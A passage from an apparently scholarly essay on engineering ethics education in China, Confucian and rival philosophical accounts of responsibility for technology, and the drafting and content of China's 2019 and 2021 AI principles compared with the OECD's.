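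The American philosopher Michael Davis defines a profession as a group of people who work for a living and also serve a shared moral ideal, beyond what law, the market and public opinion demand. He had earlier found, from only 71 engineers, that China seems to have a profession of engineering even though Chinese has no exact word for "profession". *Professionalism Among Chinese Engineers* (2020) describes a survey of 229 engineers that supported this finding.

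*Questionnaire on the Professional Ethical Awareness of Chinese Engineering Practitioners* gives more detailed figures, in a set of tables on 191 working engineers. These are probably the engineers Wei and Davis questioned for their study of China's "unwritten code". Asked what they hold paramount in their work, 64.9% chose the safety, health and well-being of the public, 16.8% their employer's interest and 12.6% their customers' interests. Most of them evidently did not get these priorities from a code, since 49.2% had never heard of any engineering society's code of ethics and 93.7% did not belong to a society.

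This is good evidence against the view that Chinese engineers lack professional values, with two reservations. First, the answer about the public used the standard phrase of American codes, and respondents may have recognised it as the one to choose. Second, the same questionnaire asked whether they liked to go beyond what law, market, morality and public opinion require, which is close to Davis's test of a profession. Only 34% said they did, and 55% were neutral, many of them explaining that meeting existing standards was good enough.

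### How the subject became compulsory

Xiao Ping published a Chinese book on engineering ethics in 2001, but universities were slow to teach the subject. In *An empirical, comparative approach to engineering ethics (education)*, Clancy, Zheng and Hung (2016) counted only four universities in China that offered a course specifically on it.

The change came from a national committee that supervises professional degrees in engineering. In August 2016 it issued an official syllabus that begins with a chapter on engineering and ethics. It also announced a launch forum at Tsinghua University in Beijing for 25 August, with Li Bocong as one of two main speakers. Li Bocong, a critic of purely professional ethics, helped to introduce the course, but this does not prove that the course follows his theory. Li Zhengfeng, a Tsinghua professor who also took part in the forum, was chief editor of the main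 textbook, *Engineering Ethics*. Twelve of its authors taught at the second training session for lecturers in January 2017, using the book and real cases.

In 2018, document number 14 from the national office for academic degrees made Engineering Ethics a compulsory common course for professional master's degrees in engineering, according to a notice from the committee. In the same notice, the committee invited about 100 more lecturers and administrators to a three-day session in Harbin that July, the fourteenth of its kind.

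The 2018 guidance for these degrees also requires graduates to support the leadership of the Communist Party, love their country, obey the law, have a strong sense of social responsibility to serve the country and the people, and show good professional ethics. As in 1941, the state comes before the profession. Guidance from April 2026 goes a little further in this direction. Its general aims call for engineers who love the Party, serve the country and are devoted to their work. These aims no longer mention social responsibility or professional ethics by name, although universities may add their own moral requirements.

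Day-to-day teaching can differ from the official aims. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan made the course compulsory in 2019, and Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2023) describe in *Situation of Engineering Ethics Education of Postgraduates in China* how they assess students there. Students answer questions about an engineer's responsibilities to the public, the environment and the profession, then discuss two of five cases. Four are real Chinese disputes or disasters: the plans for dams on the Nu River, the 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin, the 2007 protests against a chemical plant in Xiamen and the collapse that year of a bridge under construction.

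In the fifth case, which is about AI, students consider what engineers should do when designing a self-driving car if the choice with the best overall consequences conflicts with people's intuitions about right and wrong. This is a real but narrow philosophical problem. In the other four cases students have to consider officials, companies and residents, much as Li Bocong would want. The car case, at least as Zhong and colleagues summarise it, leaves out who chose the training data, who tested the system and who decided to sell it. Software engineering students complained that nothing in the course related to their field.

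### What surveys of students can show

Zhong and colleagues analysed 608 questionnaires from full-time postgraduates who took the Wuhan course between 2020 and 2022. Three-quarters were men, and 15% had work experience. After the course, 63% chose public safety and welfare as the highest value in engineering ethics, 28% chose duty and 8% the environment. Most (92%) said they would report a project's safety or quality problems to a superior first, and 85% agreed that engineers should tell the public about a project's risks.

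These last two answers are compatible, since an engineer can tell a manager first and the public later. Most American engineers would probably also start with the manager. The multiple-choice questions do not cover the hard case, in which the manager ignores the warning, as happened before the *Challenger* launch.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the course had a positive effect. Their study cannot show this, because they did not give the questionnaire to students before the course or to a comparison group who never took it. Students filled it in anonymously, but they did so as coursework and had just learned which answers their teachers considered right. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. The team collected 735 questionnaires and discarded 57, which should leave 678.

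One result does suggest a limit to what classroom teaching can do. Of the students with work experience, 79% agreed that they would always follow engineering ethics in their future work, compared with 85% of those without. Zhong and colleagues infer that exposure to real workplaces affects ethical choices. They report average scores of 3.87 out of 5 for students with work experience and 4.14 for the others, but the counts in their table give 3.98 for the first group. With that correction, the gap is small and of borderline statistical significance. This is a reason to follow graduates into their jobs, but it is not yet evidence that work makes engineers less ethical.

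In 2015, before the course was compulsory, Clancy and colleagues surveyed 172 students in four engineering classes at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of them on machine learning. They asked students to say in their own words what would make a problem a moral one, "rather than one of law, aesthetics, or another type of problem". Of the 140 who answered, 39.3% said in effect that a moral problem is a non-legal one. Another 26.4% mentioned values and 16.4% safety. When the engineering ethicist Robert McGinn asked Stanford students a similar question between 1997 and 2001, only 4.4% of the answers defined ethics as what the law does not determine, and the largest group, 32.8%, referred to consequences or harm.

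This contrast calls for caution. Students who tried out the Chinese version found that question the most confusing in the survey, and its mention of law may have suggested the answer. Clancy and colleagues read the result mainly as a sign of confusion, which they think the Stanford students shared. They also mention the old Chinese opposition between Confucian ritual and the Legalist school's reliance on law as a possible cause, but they had no interviews to test it. Clancy (2020) adds in *The Ethical Education and Perspectives of Chinese Engineering Students*, a fuller report on the survey, that the Shanghai students had received less ethics teaching than the Americans, and that what they did receive stressed moral character.

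If many engineers do think of ethics as whatever the law leaves open, each new AI regulation would seem to them to shrink the area where they have to use their own judgement. The surveys do not show how common this attitude is among the people who build AI in China. Only 25 of the 191 working engineers were in computer engineering, and Clancy and colleagues do not report the machine learning class's answers separately. In Wuhan, software students were one of the largest groups in the questionnaire, but the 196 case discussions that Zhong and colleagues analysed all came from students of civil engineering and mechanics, so the study did not test how future software engineers would reason about the self-driving car.

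The course requirement has a similar gap. It applies to professional master's degrees in engineering, so an AI developer with only a bachelor's degree, or with an academic degree in mathematics, may never have taken the course. The 2026 measures on AI ethics review also require training, which could reach some of these people at work. To find out whether training changes what they do, researchers would have to study development teams over time and record what happens when an engineer's test results could delay a launch.

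## Confucian accounts of responsibility for technology

The students Clancy surveyed in Shanghai had received ethics teaching that stressed moral character. Confucians also start from character, but they think people form it by living up to particular relationships, such as those of a child, a friend or an official. A small group of philosophers has applied this idea to engineering and, more recently, to robots and AI.

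### Roles and self-cultivation

Role ethics is the view that people's duties come mainly from their roles and relationships rather than from universal rules. *Constructing a Role Ethics Approach to Engineering Ethics Education* contrasts it with the usual Western way of teaching engineering ethics, in which a student applies abstract moral theories to a made-up case without regard to relationships with other people. A working engineer is also an employee, a colleague and perhaps a parent, and each role brings powers as well as duties. For example, an engineer who buys materials for a mine in a poor country has the power to choose local suppliers over Western companies.

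Confucians also call for the "rectification of names", which means that people with a title must fulfil the role it names. On this view, someone who approves drawings without checking them is not really an engineer, just as a father who neglects his children is not really a father.

Self-cultivation is the lifelong work of improving one's character and judgement. The *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic, describes a sequence that begins with investigating things, continues with making one's thoughts sincere and ordering one's family, and ends with bringing peace to the kingdom. An engineer who rechecks an old calculation because a student asked an awkward question is practising self-cultivation.

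*Engineers' Moral Responsibility* (Jing and Doorn, 2019) uses a similar case, from New York in 1978, to work out a Confucian account. Jing and Doorn concede that the Confucian classics have no concept that fully matches "moral responsibility", so they assemble one from several texts. Mencius, who lived about two centuries after Confucius, argued that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, without any thought of reward. Jing and Doorn conclude that responsibility grows from such feelings rather than from outside pressure, and then widens from oneself to one's family, one's profession and all living things. Their model of professional duty is Yu, the tamer of floods whom Chinese engineers later honoured with Engineers' Day. Yu is said to have passed his home three times without going in during 13 years of work on the rivers.

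The New York case concerns William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center, a Manhattan tower built in 1977. A church owned one corner of the site, so he stood the tower on four tall pillars, one under the middle of each side. A year later, a student's questions led him to check how the tower would withstand strong winds hitting it at an angle. He learned that the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them, and calculated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down could be expected about every 16 years. The Red Cross estimated that up to 200,000 people could die. LeMessurier told the lawyers, the insurers, the architect, the bank and the city, and they had the building repaired. He did not present the case to other engineers for almost two decades.

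Most textbooks present LeMessurier as admirable, and Jing and Doorn agree that he took responsibility without being forced to. The architect Eugene Kremer criticised his long silence because it kept a useful lesson from the profession. Jing and Doorn suggest that a Confucian might instead praise the silence, because it spared LeMessurier and the company shame and so preserved harmony.

This is the least convincing part of their argument. Other engineers might have been making the same mistake, and the people in their buildings gained nothing from LeMessurier's good reputation. The suggestion also recalls an old dispute over Confucius's saying that a father and son should conceal each other's wrongdoing, even the theft of a sheep. Defenders reply that concealment protects the family bond from which wider benevolence grows, and Jing and Doorn point out that many legal systems excuse people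 from testifying against a spouse. Both defences depend on family ties, which an engineer and a bank do not have.

Jing and Doorn also find that Confucian responsibility has no clear limit. They wonder whether this makes people more active or leaves nobody feeling responsible, and they leave the question to empirical research. Li Bocong's critics similarly worry that his account dilutes responsibility, but Li at least ties it to a particular project.

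### Harmony and moral imagination

In Confucian philosophy, harmony means fitting different things together so that each contributes something. According to the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the gentleman harmonises and does not merely agree, while the petty person agrees but does not harmonise. Wong (2011), in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, adds that harmony is not an unprincipled compromise either. People reach it by keeping what is acceptable in a proposal they dislike and rejecting what is objectionable in one they favour. They have to keep adjusting the result as circumstances change.

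Suppose a team is designing an alarm for hospital patients. The safety engineers want it to sound at the slightest change in heartbeat, while the nurses say that constant false alarms will teach them to ignore it. If everyone accepts the manager's threshold just to end the meeting, they have agreed without reaching harmony. If they split the difference, the alarm may still miss emergencies and annoy the nurses. A harmonious solution might combine a quiet signal for small changes with a loud one for dangerous changes, and the team would review both after a month on the ward. The team can reach such a solution only if each side says what is wrong with the other's plan. By this standard, LeMessurier's silence was not harmonious, because it kept other engineers from examining what he had done.

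Moral imagination is the ability to see what matters in a situation and to think of responses beyond the obvious ones. *Confucian Moral Imagination and Ethics Education in Engineering* (Zhu, 2020) argues that early Confucians relied on it because they were moral particularists, who drew reasons for action from the details of a situation rather than from principles fixed in advance. Zhu therefore reads the *Analects* as a log of decisions. In one passage, which Wong also cites, two students ask Confucius whether to act at once on what they learn. He tells one to wait and the other to go ahead, explaining that the first is too bold and the second too timid.

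On Zhu's account, the aim is to find the most suitable option, one that also strengthens relationships, instead of calculating the single best one. He finds four ways of training this ability in the early texts:

- observing how people treat one another and reflecting on it;
- moral thought experiments;
- extending what one has learned in the family to other people;
- "as-if" rituals, in which people act out a relationship as it ought to be.

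*Constructing a Role Ethics Approach to Engineering Ethics Education* offers an exercise in which students imagine Jessica, an engineer at a global mining company with a policy of buying local materials. She discovers that other corporations buy the materials from local people and resell them to her team at a much higher price. Her company is technically following its policy, but the community gets little from it. Students who think only of Jessica's role as an employee may see nothing wrong, while those who also imagine the local people's position may think of buying from them directly.

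Zhu recommends his approach for humanitarian projects and work across cultures, where engineers have incomplete knowledge and people hold different values. It is less suited to deciding how strong a lift cable must be. Passengers cannot check an engineer's judgement, so they need a fixed standard that the engineer must follow.

### Ritual and caring robots

Pak-Hang Wong has developed the most general Confucian ethics of technology. His 2011 paper begins with the *Dao*, or Way, the order that Confucians see in the universe and try to follow in their lives. Because the *Dao* covers both what is right and what makes a life good, Wong wants to consider them together when judging a technology. He would ask how it changes people's roles, whether it helps or hinders them in fulfilling those roles, and what habits it creates. To judge online friendship, for example, he would start with what friends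 owe each other and ask whether they can still provide it online.

Wong later decided that such accounts, including his own, had neglected ritual (*li*, 礼). Ritual includes funerals and sacrifices, but also everyday manners, such as receiving a guest or saying thank you. *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology* explains that ritual lets people communicate respect and care, trains their feelings through repeated practice, and makes dealing with one another more pleasant. Engineers can build such training into a product. Wong's example is the designer Kristina Niedderer's idea of a mobile phone that "shouts back" at people who talk too loudly in public.

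Wong also applies ritual to robots that look after elderly people. Some ethicists argue that a robot can give care without having feelings if its gestures, movements and speech express care. Wong agrees, but only if the people it serves recognise those expressions as care. In some communities people ask for help openly, while in others they expect someone to notice. A robot designed for the first kind of community might fail to help a patient from the second, because it would wait for a request that the patient would never make. Before programming a robot, designers should therefore study how people in the community already show care.

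This is practical advice, but it conflicts with another passage in the same chapter. Wong quotes Confucius as saying that people who feed their parents without respect do no more for them than they would for dogs and horses. A robot can bow and speak gently, but if it has no respect for the patient, it seems to fail this test. Wong could reply that exhausted human carers sometimes only act as if they cared, and patients still benefit. That is true, but Confucius also asked for respect.

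*The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) describes how the philosopher JeeLoo Liu rejects robots that always maximise social benefit, because they could ignore justice, kindness and personal relationships. Liu instead wants programmers to create a learning environment in which robots acquire Confucian virtues. One rule in her code for robots requires them to help people pursue moral improvement.

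An elderly woman who has stopped taking her medicine might ask her care robot to tell her son that she still takes it. A robot designed to maximise happiness might lie if it calculated that sparing the son worry would outweigh the harm. A robot following Liu's rule would have reason not to help her deceive him, and could offer to help her explain why she stopped. The rule concerns improvement that people themselves pursue, so it does not obviously permit the robot to lecture her. Someone at the manufacturer still has to decide what counts as improvement.

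Di Toro doubts that a machine without a body or feelings could have such virtues, because in Chinese thought the heart-mind (*xin*, 心) is the seat of both reason and emotion and belongs to a living body. Her doubt is a bigger problem for Liu's proposal than for Wong's, which requires only that a robot behave in ways people recognise as caring.

### Mohist and Daoist alternatives

Scholars sometimes let Confucianism stand for a much larger body of thought. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, takes it as the model for "Asian value systems". Jing and Doorn explicitly decline to do this. Confucius had rivals in ancient China, and some of them were more involved with engineering.

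The Mohists, followers of Mozi, built defences for cities under threat between the fifth and third centuries BCE. In *The Engineering Philosophy and Culture within Mohist Thought*, Wang Jinliang (2026) explains that they called for impartial care for everyone, without the priority that Confucians give to family. They judged work skilful if it benefited people and clumsy if it harmed them. They also wanted standards that everyone could follow, and they refused to supply siege weapons for unjust wars. Wang goes too far in finding forerunners of modern engineering methods in Mohist texts. But the Mohists' refusal to supply weapons is a clearer precedent for an engineer's right to refuse work than anything in the Confucian accounts above.

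Daoists value what happens spontaneously (*ziran*, 自然) and have long suspected that technology disturbs it. Modern philosophers draw different conclusions from this tradition. Di Toro reports that Robin Wang thinks AI cannot grasp spontaneity, but that its designers could learn from Daoism how to make it adapt to the unexpected. Li Chenyang finds in Daoism a reason not to insist that humans are special, and suggests that their future may lie in merging with advanced AI. The Fudan report on superintelligence draws on another rival of the Confucians, the Legalist Han Feizi.

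### An order to release an unsafe system

Suppose an engineer is testing the software for a self-driving delivery cart. In six of 200 trials at dusk, the cart fails to stop for a person in a wheelchair. Her manager tells her to approve the software anyway, because a supermarket chain expects the carts on Monday.

*Constructing a Role Ethics Approach to Engineering Ethics Education* discusses a similar case, in which a supervisor tells an engineer to fabricate data. It advises the engineer to find out what pressure the supervisor is under and to look for options besides obeying or losing the job. The engineer with the delivery cart might learn that her manager fears a penalty for late delivery. She could then propose that the carts run only at midday in an area closed to pedestrians until she has fixed the fault. This advice is sensible, and students would not get it from a textbook that covered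 only obeying or heroically refusing.

If the manager still insists, Confucian ethics requires remonstrance, which means opposing a superior openly and earnestly out of loyalty. Education About Asia, a teaching journal, credits Mencius with making this a central responsibility of scholar-officials. According to Palladium's *Confucius and the Whistleblower* (2022), Confucius taught remonstrance as an alternative to quitting dramatically and exposing the wrong publicly. The *Analects* does allow a great minister to go further and resign if he cannot serve his ruler in accordance with the Way.

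In American engineering ethics, it is more acceptable for engineers to go outside the organisation. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) presents a case in which an engineer at a boiler manufacturer finds that cheap new valves could be unsafe. His supervisor overrules him and, when he goes to senior management, fires him. The engineer then contacts a federal agency. In other cases, NSPE's ethics board found that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to take part. The board called loyalty "double-edged" because it can require an engineer to stand firm against an employer.

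Remonstrance can take great courage, but on its own it is not enough in the delivery cart case, because the manager can listen politely and release the software anyway. If the engineer then resigns, the company loses the person who best understands the fault, and people in wheelchairs still don't know about it.

Role ethics can go further, because the woman is an engineer as well as an employee, and an engineer's role includes duties to the public. *Constructing a Role Ethics Approach to Engineering Ethics Education* asks students to consider which role should come first, but it doesn't rank them. Professional codes put public safety first. A Confucian could reach the same ranking from Mencius's example of the child at the well, since the urge to save the child does not depend on any prior relationship. On that reading, the engineer should refuse to approve the software and, if the company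 releases it anyway, warn a regulator.

The engineer would also need protection. Imperial China had censors, officials whose job included correcting the ruler, although rulers sometimes punished them for it. A company could similarly give a safety officer the power to stop a release, so that she would not have to depend on her manager's goodwill.

### Does role ethics favour hierarchy?

The example suggests a wider objection, that role ethics teaches people to obey. In the *Analects*, Confucius's disciple Youzi says that young people who respect their parents and elders rarely defy their superiors. *Constructing a Role Ethics Approach to Engineering Ethics Education* quotes this remark to show how family virtues carry over into working life, but a manager who wants the carts out on Monday might also use it to demand obedience.

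Defenders reply that Confucian relationships bind both sides. Di Toro describes the five basic relationships, including those between ruler and official and between father and son, as hierarchical but reciprocal, so superiors also have duties. Another objection to role ethics is that people who are nothing more than their roles have no autonomy. The philosopher A. T. Nuyen answers that roles also motivate people to act on their obligations. In *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, Chan (2026) defends the related idea that people become moral agents more through ritual interaction than through private deliberation.

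These replies show that Confucian ethics does not demand blind obedience, but they do not make the two sides equal. A manager can dismiss an engineer who neglects her duties, but an engineer can usually only appeal to a manager who neglects his. The Diplomat's *The Elimination of Remonstrance* (2025) argues that in China procedural conformity has replaced remonstrance, and that loyalty now means measurable agreement with doctrine. It is a sweeping opinion essay, but if it is even partly right, an official can praise Confucian loyalty without tolerating the criticism that loyalty once required.

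### Confucian harmony and the Party's harmony

China's official AI principles use the word "harmony", and the 2021 norms call for "self-reflection and self-discipline". Di Toro takes both as references to Confucian thought, but the drafters could have found all these words in political documents. She also notes that President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and self-discipline is a standard term in the Party's rules for its own members.

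The Confucian ethics of technology is an even less likely source. Wong, writing in English at a Dutch university, still called the field "relatively uncharted" in 2011, seven years after Hu took up the phrase.

A Confucian could answer that the Party's slogan draws on Confucius, so the influence may be real but indirect. That is plausible, but borrowing his word would not show that officials accept his idea of harmony. Philosophers can still use that idea to criticise official practice. If harmony requires people to voice their differences, an AI company that silences its testers is not harmonious, even if it runs smoothly.

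## The national AI principles of 2019 and 2021

The word "harmony" appears in three sets of AI principles that Chinese experts drew up between 2019 and 2021. A Beijing research institute published the first, the Beijing AI Principles, in May 2019. The national expert committee on AI governance issued the Governance Principles that June and the Ethical Norms in September 2021. The AI scientist Zeng Yi contributed to all three, so readers can compare them to see which of his ideas reached the national texts.

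### Who drafted them

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has support from the science ministry and the city government, released the first text, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, on 25 May 2019. According to the academy, the lead drafter was Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tsinghua University, Peking University and an industry alliance endorsed the principles the same day. China Daily reported that the alliance involved firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Seven of the 15 principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. They have no legal force. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) noted that they did not come from the central government, although the science ministry had very likely approved them.

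The Governance Principles followed on 17 June, less than twelve weeks after the national committee first met. New America's *Translation* (2019), which gives the principles in English, lists seven members:

- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the chair, whose Tsinghua profile gives his fields as public policy, innovation policy and crisis management, and his doctorate as engineering and public policy, from Carnegie Mellon University;
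- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who works on brain-inspired AI;
- Huang Tiejun of Peking University, a technologist;
- Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law;
- Li Renhan of Shanghai University;
- Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com;
- Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii.

In *Ethical A.I. in China*, Pingjing Yang describes Gao and Li Renhan as legal scholars, and places Li Renhan at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead. Yang also lists the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Li Meng of the science ministry among the attendees of the first meeting.

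No member came from a philosophy department. Zeng comes closest. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) includes philosophy and ethics among his research interests, and BrainCog's *Yi Zeng* lists a professorship in the School of Humanities at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Li Bocong teaches. Zeng may not have held that post in 2019, and a shared employer does not show that he used Li's ideas.

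The committee issued the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. They took effect on publication, but only as guidance. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an American translation, points out that the Norms specify no means of enforcement and no punishment. The science ministry's announcement mentions research, drafting and consultation, but names no individual drafters. Pingjing Yang credits Zeng's research centre with contributing to both national texts.

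### Eight principles and six norms

The Chinese text of the Governance Principles has eight headings:

1. Harmony and friendliness (和谐友好): AI should serve humanity's common well-being, conform to human values and promote harmony between humans and machines.
2. Fairness and justice (公平公正): developers should remove bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusiveness and sharing (包容共享): AI should help disadvantaged groups and poorer regions, and nobody should monopolise data or platforms.
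4. Respect for privacy (尊重隐私): people should be able to know how others use their data and withdraw permission.
5. Security and controllability (安全可控): systems should become more transparent, reliable and open to audit.
6. Shared responsibility (共担责任): everyone involved should obey the law and answer for a defined part.
7. Open collaboration (开放协作): disciplines, institutions and countries should work together.
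8. Agile governance (敏捷治理): regulators should deal with risks promptly as the technology develops, and study the dangers of more advanced AI.

The six basic norms in the Ethical Norms are to enhance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Collaboration and agile governance remain as duties of managers. The ethical literacy heading is new and includes an instruction not to underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks.

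The fourth norm, on controllable and trustworthy AI (可控可信), is also more concrete than its 2019 counterpart. It gives people the right to refuse a service that AI provides, and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system's operation at any time. A committee cannot make these rights enforceable, but an engineer could at least test whether a product lets users stop it.

### Duties of those who manage, develop, supply and use AI

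Under the basic norms, the committee listed 18 specific requirements, sorted by activity. A company that builds a system, sells it and uses it in its own offices therefore has three sets of duties.

Management here means planning strategy, making laws and standards, allocating resources and supervising. So the managers are largely officials, unlike the project managers in Li Bocong's theory. They should watch for risks, set an example and avoid chasing quick results. Under one article, they should also respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and must not use power improperly against individuals or organisations.

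Under the Norms, developers should improve their data, make systems more transparent and robust, and look for bias. They should also review their own work and not take part in AI research that violates ethics. The Norms apply to individuals as well as organisations, so an engineer could cite this article when refusing an assignment, but it offers no protection if her employer then dismisses her.

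Suppliers should respect competition rules and control quality. They should tell users that a product contains AI, explain its limits and provide an easy way to stop using it. They also need plans for emergencies and compensation. Users should learn how a system works, avoid using it where it is unsuitable, and report security flaws and gaps in the law.

In the earlier example of software that ranks job applicants, the supplier would have to explain the software's limits to the employer, who is the user. The woman whom the software rejects is not a user, because she doesn't buy, consume or operate it. The employer should consider her interests because she is a stakeholder, but no specific article obliges anyone to tell her that software ranked her. There is also no section for investors, whom Li Bocong includes in the engineering community.

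### "Shared responsibility"

Under the heading *gongdan zeren* (共担责任), or "shouldering responsibility together", the committee called for an accountability mechanism that makes clear the responsibilities of developers, users and *shouyongzhe* (受用者). New America translates the last term as "beneficiaries", though here it could also mean those on the receiving end. With an AI system that reads medical scans, the developer would be the company, the user the doctor and the *shouyongzhe* the patient, but the committee does not explain what the patient should be responsible for.

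Sharing responsibility here means that each party has its own part, which answers the worry about diluted responsibility better than a general appeal to the community would. But the committee did not say how large each part is or who decides. It also did not adopt the most distinctive element of Li Bocong's theory, that stakeholders should help make the decision. The clause gives people a right to know about risks and effects, which a company could satisfy by issuing a notice after making its decisions.

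### Humans as the finally responsible party

The fifth norm of 2021 is to uphold the principle that humans are the final *zeren zhuti* (责任主体), or responsible party. *Zeren* can mean either moral responsibility or legal liability, and the English translations differ accordingly. CSET's translation uses "ultimately responsible entities", while AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy of a translation from Zeng's research centre, uses "ultimate liable subjects".

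The Chinese word for "humans" here is *renlei* (人类), which usually means humankind, not a particular person. The phrase therefore rules out the excuse that the machine decided, but it does not specify which human is responsible. In the hiring case, the employer could not blame the software but could still blame the supplier. That question falls under the norm's next sentence, which calls on people to clarify the responsibilities of stakeholders.

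The later rules on ethics review use the same term for specific organizations rather than for humankind. Dai Yibin, a philosopher at Shanghai University, quotes the 2025 draft of these rules in the newspaper Xinmin Evening News. The draft makes each university, research institute, medical institution or company the *zeren zhuti* for managing the ethics of its own AI work. This gives regulators an identifiable party, such as a company, that they can summon.

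### "Optimising symbiosis"

The Beijing AI Principles call on people to cope with the impact of AI "with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal, a technology adviser to the United Nations, reports Zeng's explanation that the phrase refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing. The usual Chinese word for symbiosis, *gongsheng* (共生), literally means "living together". Biologists count parasitism as a form of symbiosis, so "optimizing" presumably means that the relationship should benefit everyone in it.

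The phrase appears in a principle about cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race". The principle does not discuss living with machines. The blogger greentfrapp, who read the Chinese original, also summarised the principle in *Beijing's AI Principles* (2019) as cooperation between fields and organisations, and found no significant difference between the Chinese and English versions.

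In slides for a 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng traces the phrase to Confucian harmony and illustrates it with the idiom *hezhong gongji* (和衷共济), roughly "to cross the river together with one heart". He extends harmony from the family to other countries and then to AI. The slides also mention the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African idea of ubuntu, so he was not presenting harmony as uniquely Chinese.

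In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), Zeng's research centre went further, predicting that humans will probably no longer be at the top of the "intelligence pyramid". The centre wanted to refine the human-centred vision of AI, and Zeng continued this line of thought in later work on how humans and AI might align with each other.

The national committee kept "human-machine harmony" in both its texts but left out symbiosis, and in 2021 it added that AI must always remain under human control. Li Meng, by then a former vice-minister, took a similar position at the China Development Forum in March 2026. He spoke of humans and machines evolving together, but insisted that humans must play the leading role and never let AI acquire the ability to escape their control.

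### Comparison with the OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, released its AI principles on 22 May 2019. China was not among the 42 countries that adopted them, but it belongs to the G20, which supported principles taken from the OECD's text on 9 June (G20, 2019). China's national committee published its own list eight days later.

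| Governance Principles | Nearest OECD principle | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Both seek well-being; only the Chinese list has human-machine harmony |
| Fairness and justice | Human-centred values and fairness | Both seek fairness; only the OECD adds democratic values |
| Inclusiveness and sharing | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Largely the same; only the Chinese list opposes data monopolies |
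| Respect for privacy | Human-centred values and fairness | Reworded: a separate principle in China, one value among several for the OECD |
| Security and controllability | Transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety | Reworded: one Chinese principle covers two OECD ones |
| Shared responsibility | Accountability | Reworded: the Chinese list adds beneficiaries |
| Open collaboration | None | The OECD puts cooperation in its separate advice to governments |
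| Agile governance | None | The OECD gives governments similar advice; only the Chinese list mentions more advanced AI |

The most important differences concern politics. The OECD wants those who build and run AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The Chinese committee also tells people to obey the law, but it does not mention democracy. China had supported the G20 principles, which do mention it, shortly before the committee left it out. The OECD also wants people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the result, but the Governance Principles contain no such right.

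The first principle of the 2019 text includes respect for *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), the rights and interests of humankind. New America translates this as "respecting human rights", but the standard Chinese term for human rights is *renquan* (人权), which appears in the Ethical Norms two years later. The 2019 text was therefore further from the OECD's than the translation suggests. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, warns readers not to take the term "human rights" as support for liberal democracy. The warning still applies, since the Party also interprets *renquan* in its own way.

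Translation has also exaggerated one difference between Chinese and European principles. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) contrasts European Union guidelines, under which AI "must be fair", with Chinese ones that ask people to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The instruction to eliminate bias and discrimination has no such qualification in the Chinese text of the Governance Principles. The paper's other example is sound. The EU requires transparency, while the Chinese committee asks developers to keep improving it, which is harder to violate.

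### Where the phrases came from

A scholar could be linked to these texts by having taken part in the drafting, by shared wording or by being named as a source. The opening of the Ethical Norms cites two sources, the Governance Principles and the State Council's 2017 plan for developing AI, and the drafters named no philosopher or engineer. According to MERICS, the 2017 plan already called for the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI, so the emphasis on control came at least partly from the government.

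"Optimising symbiosis" is the phrase most clearly linked to one person, Zeng, who led the drafting, had promoted similar ideas before and later explained what he meant. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu urged a move from "human-centred" to "harmonious" principles that would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Zeng probably also helped bring "human-machine harmony" into the Governance Principles, although harmony was such a common political word that another member could have suggested it.

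The same paper is good evidence of foreign influence. Zeng and colleagues, funded by a research centre of the science ministry, compared 27 lists of AI principles from organisations such as Google, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the British House of Lords. The only Chinese list was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which Zeng had initiated. The team sorted keywords into ten topics, all of which appear in the Governance Principles: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability and very advanced AI.

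Anyone who drew up AI principles in 2019 would have covered most of these topics, so the overlap does not prove that the committee worked from the paper. But very advanced AI was a less obvious topic. Zeng and colleagues had found that most lists of principles ignored it, and they had recommended long-term planning for it. The Beijing AI Principles mention superintelligence by name, and the eighth Governance Principle calls for research on the risks of "more advanced" AI. Zeng is a plausible link between the paper and the two sets of principles.

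"Shared responsibility" cannot be traced in the same way. Accountability was among the ten topics, and MERICS mentions a 2018 white paper from a Chinese standards institute that recommended "liability" and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". No evidence connects the phrase to Li Bocong. The idea that humans are ultimately responsible also had foreign precedents. The paper by Zeng and colleagues quotes an IEEE principle that AI should always be subordinate to human judgement and control.

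Zeng had also been on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics since 2020, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. UNESCO's recommendation, which also places ultimate responsibility on humans, dates from November 2021, two months after the Ethical Norms, and ideas could have travelled in either direction between the two documents.

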